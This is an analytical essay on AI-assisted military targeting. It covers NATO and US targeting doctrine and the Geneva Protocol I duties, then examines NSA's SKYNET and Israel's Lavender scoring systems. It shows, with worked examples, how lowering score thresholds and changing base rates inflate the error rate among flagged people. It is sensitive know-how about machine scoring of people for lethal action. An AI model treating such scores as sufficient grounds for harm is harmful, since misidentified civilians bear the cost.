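# AI-assisted targeting and human judgment in decisions to kill

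## How a strike is decided and what human judgment must supply

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software, increasingly built with machine learning, to help armed forces find, identify, rank and attack people and objects. Much of this software is only advisory. It sorts surveillance data and proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects. Some weapons select and attack targets themselves, and for years diplomats argued mainly about those. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) links the newer interest in advisory software to reports of its use in the war between Russia and Ukraine and by Israel in Gaza.

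Analysts, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and weapon operators each decide part of a planned strike. Defenders of AI-assisted targeting often answer critics by saying that a human still makes the decision. Whether that is true of a given strike depends on what these people did and could have done, and it is rarely enough to look at only one of them.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military term for the sequence from finding a possible target to assessing the attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *JP 3-60* (2018) has almost the same six. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

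The cycle starts with political guidance from the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments and approves broad sets of targets. The commander of the joint force then sets objectives, and the operation plan specifies who may approve which attacks, a power NATO calls target engagement authority. A commander who holds this authority may be allowed to delegate it, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage, so the officer who approves a strike can be well below the top of the force.

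In the second phase, target development, intelligence analysts study an enemy system such as an air-defence network, identify its parts and open a folder on each candidate target. The folder must establish what the target is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence staff check the quality of the folder. Operations staff then lead validation, which checks the target against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law, and assesses the accuracy and credibility of the sources. A board chaired by the commander or a delegate, with a legal adviser present, puts the validated targets on a list. Protected places and objects go on a separate no-strike list.

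US forces have a further, optional check called vetting, in which intelligence agencies outside the command examine how analysts have characterised a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or possible dual use, saying that vetting every target would exhaust the agencies' capacity. An unfavourable response does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

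Targeting officers next work out which weapon could produce the wanted effect, where it should land and how to limit the damage. Certified analysts prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian deaths, injuries and property damage. The commander receives the results, sets priorities and approves a final list of targets, which is a formal order for subordinate commands to engage them.

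Those commands plan the missions, and a pilot, a drone crew or an artillery unit carries them out. These operators must still use their own judgment after a strike is approved higher up. NATO expects them to rely on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained, and to call for the attack to be cancelled or suspended if the target turns out not to be military. In the last phase, assessment, staff estimate the physical damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings are used in the next round of target development, so an error that nobody catches during assessment can be treated as evidence in that round.

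Lawyers advise from the beginning. They review targets and may request more intelligence, but the commander remains responsible for the attack. NATO also stresses keeping formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially for target development and the commander's approval. An investigator would start with those records. A place on a target list proves little by itself, because NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and warns that the word "target" does not mean an attack would be lawful.

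### How much time the target allows

A deliberate target is one that staff plan and review in advance. Some have a scheduled time of attack. Others are "on call," meaning that forces wait to attack until they locate the target. Forces find and attack a dynamic target during operations, usually within the current 24-hour planning period. It may be a known target that nobody had selected for that day, or one nobody expected to find.

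The 24 hours are a planning horizon and a poor guide to how long a person spends on the evidence. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for only minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of target but accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. They treat a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. That rule is sensible for a launcher that has just fired, but it gives much less guidance when an analyst has inferred a man's role in an armed group from his telephone contacts, because people then disagree about how much evidence is enough.

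On-call targets complicate the comparison. A military may spend weeks deciding that a certain commander is a lawful target, but only seconds deciding that the person now entering a building is that commander. An official who cites the weeks of review is describing only the first decision.

### Advice, attack and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who may accept or reject them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It works from a target profile, which is a set of features its sensors can recognise. It does not need AI in the modern sense, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

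Blanchard and Bruun use the false positive, a civilian whom the system flags as a fighter, to show how autonomous weapons differ in practice from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon attacks that civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. So with an autonomous weapon, people must exercise judgment beforehand, by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, and by foreseeing what the weapon will encounter there. With a decision-support system, nearly everything depends on whether the user can recognise and reject a bad recommendation.

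Advisory software also reaches much further into the targeting cycle than an autonomous weapon, which performs its task during the execution of a mission. Decision-support tools can nominate, rank and follow targets, suggest munitions and help assess the damage. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) object to the assumption that such tools are benign because they merely assist. They argue that software that selects and nominates targets can constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions, or exclude it.

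Public debate usually sorts systems by the position of a person relative to a "loop" of detection, decision and attack:

- With a person *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack a target until someone orders it to.
- With a person *on* the loop, the machine attacks by itself while someone supervises and can stop it.
- With people *out of* the loop, the machine attacks and nobody is in a position to intervene.

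The same weapon can move between these positions. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. A crew watching in auto-fire is on the loop as long as it has time to react. Because hardware alone does not determine the category, Blanchard and Bruun advise policymakers to look at how people have configured a system and who must authorise what.

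A more serious weakness of the labels is that they describe the last step before an attack, where every decision-support system has a person in the loop by definition. A system therefore gets the same label whether its reviewer reads a file for an hour or presses "approve" after a few seconds.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, addresses this problem in observations attached to Arthur Holland Michel's report for the organisation. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* describes how one complex system can combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. The user is left to judge only whether to trust the system, which becomes harder with every step the system takes over. Holland Michel cites estimates that tasks could shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. The ICRC calls the person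 at the end of such a process a "rubber stamp".

### The duties that the law places on people

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 states the basic rule, and Articles 49 to 52 give the details. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose protection only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally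 used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

*Precautions* are the steps that attackers must take to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong, and must warn civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the time. In Quéguiner's view, these rules set clear standards of conduct, even though their wording is flexible enough to allow for inevitable mistakes. A strike on the wrong building therefore does not in itself prove a breach, and an inquiry has to examine what people did to check the target.

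*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 51(5)(b) sets out this rule, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to refrain from launching such an attack. Lawyers and engineers disagree about how far the comparison can be computed. NATO uses a standard method to estimate collateral damage but leaves the legal judgment to the commander. For each target, the commander must decide whether the expected harm is excessive, even when it falls within a level that superiors have already approved.

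In April 2010, 169 states were bound by Protocol I, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). States that have not ratified it include the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey. They are bound instead by customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as obligatory. According to the ICRC's casebook, the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities run parallel to the Protocol and cover wars against armed groups as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches this law, identifies Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law as the central duty of precaution.

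The presumption of civilian status is less settled. In a reservation to NATO's 2021 doctrine, the United States denied that customary law contains such a presumption for persons or objects, and argued that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* reproduces the new passage of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. A footnote qualifies the rule, and the Pentagon added that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The American wording is arguably easier to satisfy than the treaty's, because information can "indicate" a military objective while doubt remains, and under Article 50 that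 doubt would protect the person. Much then depends on whether a machine's flag alone counts as such information.

There is also disagreement about who must perform these duties. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A contributor to the Sanremo Roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) sees no reason to read the Protocol that way. On this view, the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to carry it out, and it usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. It would therefore apply to a drone operator who sees children arrive and can abort the strike.

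A more radical argument is that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must complete it, so a machine might one day do it as well as a person. The ICRC rejects this, arguing that people must make the legal determinations because only people can be held accountable for them. The text of Article 57 gives the ICRC some support, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify how much of the analysis they must do unaided. The ICRC itself accepts computerised aids, though it considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information.

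### When a person may be attacked

Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets because of their status, with exceptions for medical and religious personnel and for anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. An attacker does not need to know a soldier's name or what the soldier has recently done. The evidence of a soldier's status usually comes from uniforms, vehicles and positions.

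Armed groups seldom offer such evidence, so the law on their members is disputed. In its 2009 interpretive guidance, the ICRC proposed that a person can be attacked as a member of an armed group only if he has a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in the fighting. Under this test, recruiters, financiers and propagandists without such a role remain civilians. The US *Law of War Manual* more broadly permits attacks on people who are formally or functionally part of the group.

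Civilians who do not belong to an armed group lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to help one side at the expense of the other. Planting a bomb meets these conditions, but selling food to the bomber does not. Treaties do not define direct participation. NATO acknowledges that its members interpret the concept differently and tells them to decide case by case.

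On any of these readings, the answer depends on a particular person's function in the group, or on what he is doing and when. The law therefore calls for individualisation, which means judging a person or building on evidence about that person or building, and not only on resemblance to a category. A fighter's brother may phone the same numbers, visit the same houses and travel the same roads as the fighter. That resemblance is a reason to look closer, but it cannot show which of the two men has a combat function, and an analyst who relies on it alone has skipped a step needed to treat either man lawfully. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar position in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the civilian concerned.

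Attackers can assess a person individually without knowing his name. A crew that sees an unidentified man firing a mortar has better evidence than one that has a man's full biography but only infers his affiliation. Buildings also need individual assessment, and the evidence about them goes out of date. A warehouse that stored rockets last year is a military objective today only if its present or intended use, or some other feature, still makes it one.

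### Five questions to ask of a human decision

The following list draws on the duties above and on the ICRC's conditions for independent scrutiny of a system's output, but no treaty contains it. It applies separately to each person who an armed force says made the decision.

1. **Did the person have independent evidence?** Two reports count as two sources only if they do not descend from the same data. An analyst who checks a flag against a summary that the same software produced from the same telephone records has consulted one source twice. The ICRC recommends systems that let users compare an output with another source of information.

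2. **Did the person have enough time?** The law sets no minimum, so the measure is the work that the judgment required. A minute may suffice to recognise a rocket launcher in firing position, but hardly to test an inference about someone's role that rests on months of surveillance. US Army guidance that the ICRC cites treats "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

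3. **Was the person competent to judge?** This takes knowledge of the law and of the place, including what ordinary behaviour looks like there. It also takes knowledge of how the software fails in such conditions. Holland Michel's analysis suggests that users of complex systems may be willing to examine an output and still be unable to.

4. **Did the person have the authority to refuse?** A lawyer who can only advise against a strike lacks it, and so may an analyst who can record a doubt but not stop the process. In coalitions, governments have used a "red card holder", a national officer who can withhold their forces from an attack. NATO removed its references to that role from the 2021 doctrine. Formal authority may also mean little where a refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs a click.

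5. **Could a refusal change the outcome?** It could not if the target simply went to the next reviewer, or if the weapon was already beyond recall. Records of refusals that stopped attacks are strong evidence that review had an effect. Their absence is weaker evidence of the opposite, because the nominations may have been sound, and an investigator would need to know what happened when a bad one came through.

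## Scoring people as threats

Members of armed groups seldom wear uniforms, so analysts often infer membership from behaviour. Software can make the same inference about everyone in a territory at once. Its developers start with labelled examples, which are records of people analysts already regard as members. They describe each person by features, such as how far he travels or whom he telephones. A learning program then finds the combinations of features that best separate these people from the rest of the population, and scores everyone by how closely they resemble them. An officer chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list of suspects.

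Throughout this process, people decide who counts as a known member, which records to collect and where to set the threshold. None of those decisions is about the particular man who ends up on the list, though the law requires somebody to judge his case.

### Signature strikes and SKYNET

Analysts were judging people to be threats from their behaviour before software did. From 2008 the CIA attacked people in Pakistan whose names it did not know, because their behaviour fitted a pattern, or "signature", that analysts associated with militants. American officials called these attacks signature strikes, to distinguish them from "personality strikes" on identified individuals. President Obama allowed signature strikes in Yemen in 2012. On 17 March 2011 a drone strike killed about 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. Journalists and lawyers have since described it as a signature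 strike. Pakistani officials and survivors said tribal elders had called the meeting to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials maintained that the dead were militants.

Whether such a strike can be lawful depends on the signature. In a region where many civilians carry weapons, travelling in a convoy of armed men is much weaker evidence that someone is a lawful target than firing a mortar. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed by drones as "unknown", which suggests that doubt about their status often remained after the attack.

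The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, tried to automate a related inference in a programme called SKYNET. Edward Snowden leaked a June 2012 presentation on the programme, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides. The analysts had seven phone identities that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used metadata, meaning records of when, where and with whom a phone connected, but not the content of calls. They also chose not to trace calls outward from the known couriers, so a stranger to all seven could score highly by travelling as the couriers did.

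The analysts described each phone by 80 features of its use and movements. Their first method, which compared each phone with the average courier, performed badly. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each sort phones by a series of tests on the features. To check it, they held back one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and tested whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and added phones from those reports to the training data, which reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

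Even at those low rates, a search of 55 million phones would produce many false alarms, about 99,000 at 0.18% and about 4,400 at 0.008%. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is a generous assumption, the better model would find 500 of them, and roughly nine in ten of the phones it flagged would still belong to other people. Patrick Ball, who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made this argument to the technology site Ars Technica. Boing Boing (2016) quoted him as saying that real terrorists are such a small part of the population that even a low false positive rate misidentifies many people. He added that the model would overlook terrorists who behave differently from those in the training data.

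Ball also criticized the validation. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported his objection that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records to train and test the model. The slides partly address this by describing how the analysts held out each courier in turn. They are less clear about whether the analysts also kept the random phones used for testing separate from those used for training. If they did not, the false alarm rate in the slides is probably too low.

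Even a correctly run test would have been weak with only seven positive examples, because finding or missing one courier moves the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven entries were phone identities, and if two of them belonged to one man, or to men who travelled together, holding one back did not make a fair test. For the extra training examples, the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they had partly selected the examples by the behaviour that the model was supposed to discover.

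The analysts ran the model on all 55 million phones and looked at the top of the ranking instead of everything above a threshold. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", or selected by the NSA for surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. So the model picked up something that interested intelligence officers. But the other 479 remained unexplained, and an NSA decision to monitor a phone does not show that its owner is a courier, let alone a fighter.

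Analysts thought the top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief. The Intercept (2015) noted that he had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter on that beat has reason to visit many of the places a courier visits. The slide gave Zaidan's number on a terrorism watch list, labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, and noted his employer. Dawn's *Al Jazeera's Islamabad journalist put on US watch list* reported his reply that inferring membership from a journalist's contacts and call logs was "an absurd distortion of the truth". An analyst who saw both the high score and the watch-list entry might have treated them as independent evidence, although both could have come from the same reporting trips.

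Nobody has shown publicly that a SKYNET score led to a strike. *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, an Ars Technica article by Grothoff and Porup, based the connection on a remark by a former director of the CIA and NSA that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA declined to tell journalists how it used the results. In Just Security's assessment, officials more likely treated such analysis as one of several sources that informed decisions by analysts, operators and commanders. The slides are therefore better evidence of how a military-intelligence agency tests a scoring system than of how anyone was chosen for killing.

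### How Lavender produces a list

Much more is known about the use of Lavender, an Israeli system for scoring the residents of Gaza, because soldiers who worked with it have talked to journalists. The main account is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In it, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers describe their part in using AI to generate human targets after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

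According to these officers, before that war the only people the army attacked in their homes were senior commanders. An officer first had to compile evidence of the commander's role and find out where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. There were tens of thousands of these men, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior ones. Lavender was used to identify them. It analysed surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

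Human Rights Watch (2024) added some technical detail from a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a tool, first used in Gaza in 2021, for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool relied on positive-unlabelled learning, a method used when developers have confirmed examples of only one group, in this case some known militants, and everyone else is unlabelled. The method can work when the known examples are accurate and typical, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in calling the result largely guesswork. But developers are left without a set of confirmed civilians on whom to measure how often the software is wrong.

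The features appear in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200. He proposed a "target machine" that would use hundreds or thousands of them, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. People would choose the first features, and the software would later find more on its own. Sources later confirmed to The Washington Post that Lavender used features like these, and said it also used the appearance of a person's name in Hamas files. A name in a membership file is direct evidence of affiliation, though not necessarily of fighting, while a new phone alone is hardly evidence of anything.

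War also makes such behaviour less suspicious. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so moving house became ordinary. One of the officers told +972 that Gazans constantly changed phones during the war, lost them or gave them to relatives. Two of Lavender's warning signs would therefore have become common among civilians just as the army began to rely on its scores. If the developers had trained it on peacetime records, those signs would have been less reliable in wartime. It is not publicly known whether anyone adjusted for this.

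Errors could enter through the labels too. A source who had worked with the data science team said that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, training the model on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and included civil defence workers, who rescue people from bombed buildings. A model trained on such examples treats a rescuer's pattern of communication as a sign of militancy. Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about Israel's broad official definitions, under which the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations. A reviewer who applied the developers' definition would miss these errors, because under that definition a civil defence worker flagged as an operative would count as a correct result.

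### Three figures from the +972 report

Discussions of Lavender usually repeat three figures from the +972 report, each of which should be interpreted with care: 37,000 names, a 10% error rate and checks of 20 seconds.

Four of the officers said that about 37,000 people had been marked as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer identified as B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure is a count of potential targets, and the report does not establish how many of them the army attacked. The army's spokesperson denied that such a kill list existed.

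The 10% figure comes from a manual check of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. According to the sources, the reviewers found that 90% had been correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas, and about two weeks into the war the army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt the lists. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of only three or four percentage points either way. The reviewers' criterion is a bigger source of uncertainty, because affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, is broader than membership of its military wing, and +972's account refers sometimes to one and sometimes to the other.

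This 10% is the share of flagged people who were not militants, whereas SKYNET's 0.18% is a false positive rate, the share of all non-militants whom the software flagged. If one in ten of 37,000 names was wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, which might still be well under 1% of Gaza's civilians. An official could truthfully cite either percentage, but the smaller one would sound more reassuring.

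The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent that long on each target, dozens of times a day. He used the time to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no female members. He said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources also said that confirming the target's sex was the only check required for junior suspects. This check could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not cases where he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said made up most of Lavender's mistakes. A separate programme, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man came home.

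### The army's denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A longer statement, IDF (2024), adds that inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

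The army's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. The speaker, whom +972 calls "Colonel Yoav", said his team ranked people by their similarity to known militants and then set a threshold. He did not name Lavender, so the army could reply that he was describing another tool. But The Washington Post did its own interviews, and its sources also described Lavender as a program that scores people.

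The rest of the army's statement is mostly about procedure and may be correct, since written rules can require independent analysis even if a unit under pressure skips it. But the statement is incompatible with the officers' claim that the army itself had authorised them to act on Lavender's results without looking at the underlying intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the system on the ground that it belongs only to "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Whether that defence holds also depends on what happened after the preliminary part.

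Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts of +972's anonymous sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, states that a full assessment is impossible unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports that separate sources confirmed the army widely used Lavender. This supports the system's existence and importance, but not any particular account of the review.

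The most useful independent evidence on the review comes from *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. According to the Post, analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, its counterpart for buildings and other physical targets, which took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. Two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

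*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this Post article in a footnote as grounds for thinking that early reports of decisions taken in seconds were "likely incorrect". It suggests that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. The range of three minutes to five hours contradicts any claim that every target got 20 seconds. However, the range covers two systems, one of them for physical targets. The same article also reports periods when soldiers checked only the target's sex, and confirming that a voice is male takes seconds. The article is therefore evidence against the claim that decisions took seconds throughout the war, but it supports that claim for some units at some times.

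The second half of the footnote is more persuasive, and +972's own sources agree with it. Commanders knew that the software made mistakes and decided to accept them. One officer recalled that under the protocol, even if "you don't know for sure that the machine is right", it was statistically fine. That was a human decision, but commanders made it in advance about thousands of people, and it does not supply the missing judgment about each of them.

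It is also unclear how long the minimal checks lasted. E., one of the officers +972 interviewed, said the army carried out mass strikes on junior militants only in the first week or two, then stopped mainly to save munitions. But other sources said approval to adopt the lists came about two weeks into the war. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, the reporter Yuval Abraham said the male-only check lasted for many months. An investigator would want the dated orders and the system's logs, which should show when each name entered the list, what an analyst opened before approving it, and how long the review took.

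### What happens when an officer lowers the threshold

B. described days when the army had run out of people with high enough ratings. Senior officers were shouting for more targets, so the army "attacked at a lower threshold". The list grew, and civil defence workers and police officers began to appear on it. Lowering the threshold reduces accuracy much more than people might expect, as an invented example shows.

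In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are not. At a strict threshold, the software flags 60% of the fighters and 0.25% of the others. At a looser threshold, it flags 80% of the fighters and 1% of the others.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Names added by loosening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Others flagged | 2,425 | 9,700 | 7,275 |
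| Total flagged | 20,425 | 33,700 | 13,275 |
| Share who are not fighters | 11.9% | 28.8% | 54.8% |

At the strict setting, about one name in eight is wrong, which is close to the error rate the officers reported for Lavender. Lowering the threshold raises the error rate to 28.8% across the whole list. But the officer who lowers it is deciding only about the 13,275 new names, and slightly more than half of those people are not fighters.

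Lowering the threshold adds names that are less likely to belong to fighters than those already on the list. Fighters who closely resemble known members scored highly and passed the strict threshold. Further down the ranking there are fewer fighters and many more civilians, so with each step down, a larger share of the names added are wrong. If the army checked Lavender at one threshold and then attacked at a lower one, its finding of 90% accuracy did not apply to the people it added. A new sample of the entire list would also understate the error rate among the additions, because the earlier, more accurate names would raise the average. Reviewers would have to sample the additions separately.

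Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is the share of fighters in the population to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fighters that the software detects and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flagged people who are not fighters is

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

At the strict setting this gives 0.002425 / (0.002425 + 0.018), or 11.9%. Suppose the army takes the same software, with the same threshold, to a place where only 3,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters. The software flags 1,800 fighters and about 2,490 others, so 58% of the people on the list are not fighters. The base rate also differs within a territory. It is lower among women than men and among old men than young ones, and it falls in a district that the fighters have left. The person who has to approve one name cannot see these differences in a single accuracy figure for the entire system.

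No threshold is mathematically correct. In the example, the strict threshold leaves 12,000 fighters off the list and the loose one leaves off 6,000, and a commander may reasonably fear what the unlisted fighters will do. The loose list could be sensible for choosing whom to investigate, because an error wastes an hour of an analyst's time. But bombing everyone on it would mean attacking 7,275 more non-fighters than the strict list would, in order to reach 6,000 more fighters, not counting other people in the buildings. An inquiry therefore needs to know who set the threshold, and whether that officer thought the list would be used to select people for investigation or for attack.

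### Can a score be evidence about an individual?

Suppose the software performs as claimed, and nine in ten of the men it scores above the threshold are fighters. An officer has one of these men on his screen and knows only that his score is above the threshold.

The case for treating the score as evidence is that all evidence depends on generalisations. An officer believes an informant because informants with that record are usually right, though informants also lie, act on grudges and misidentify people. Just Security finds no particular reason in the law of war to treat a programme like SKYNET as inherently different from a human informant or a soldier observing from the ground. All of them can be wrong, and the legal question is how much weight the decision-maker gives them. A military can also at least try to measure the error rate of software. B. made a similar argument when he told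 +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

One objection to targeting a man because of his score is that the score describes men who resemble him. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a well-known example in the 1970s. A thousand people watch a rodeo, only 499 of them paid, and the organisers sue one spectator picked at random. He more likely than not got in without paying, yet most people think the organisers should lose because they have no evidence about what he in particular did. Raising the probability to nine in ten does not obviously remove the objection. A man who left Hamas two years ago may still have the same relatives, neighbours and phone contacts, so his score could stay the same even though the fact that matters, his role in the fighting, has changed.

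The organisers picked Cohen's spectator at random, whereas Lavender flags a man using records of his own calls and movements. That difference matters, but how much depends on what the records show. If a man's score is high because he sent messages arranging rocket launches, there is strong individual evidence against him, and the officer should read the messages, but if it is high because he moved house twice and shares a chat group with a militant, there is very little. A number from 1 to 100 does not distinguish between these men. Just Security warns that analysing associations could in effect replace the legal test of direct participation with one of social connection.

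The more defensible position is that a score can be a reason to investigate someone and can add weight to other evidence, but cannot justify killing him without independent evidence of his role. If the Post's account is right, the Israeli army's practice before the war was close to this, because it required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Reducing the requirement to one piece weakened it, but replacing it with a check of the target's sex meant treating the score as sufficient evidence of his role.

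People cannot weigh a score properly unless they know it is a score. A former senior official told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from human sources or from an algorithm, and he doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew. A commander might therefore mistake a measure of resemblance for an analyst's judgment of a man. The information did exist lower in the organisation, where analysts could open the data behind a prediction.

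A military that invests heavily in scoring may neglect evidence that would clear people. According to Just Security, far more resources go to identifying targets than to verifying that someone is a civilian. Lavender's reported features fit that pattern, since all of them raise a person's rating. A careful reviewer would look equally hard for evidence that would lower it, such as a rescue worker's shift roster or a record that a phone had changed hands.

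### Police and immigration enforcement

Police forces also use software to predict who is dangerous, but they need a stronger individual justification for using force than armies do. Under international human rights standards, an officer may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Gang membership is never enough, whereas membership of an enemy's fighting forces can be enough in war. In the United States, even an arrest requires probable cause, and the Supreme Court held in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) that being near people under suspicion does not establish it. A high score derived from a man's contacts would face the same objection. Human Rights Watch compares Lavender with predictive policing. It argues that processing data on people not suspected of a crime undermines the presumption of innocence, and that doing the same in war undermines the presumption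 that a person is a civilian.

In American immigration enforcement, a match can override other evidence even under these stricter rules. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search for them in government databases. The app suggests who someone is and does not predict what they will do. That year, the news site 404 Media quoted Congressman Bennie Thompson as saying that ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship.

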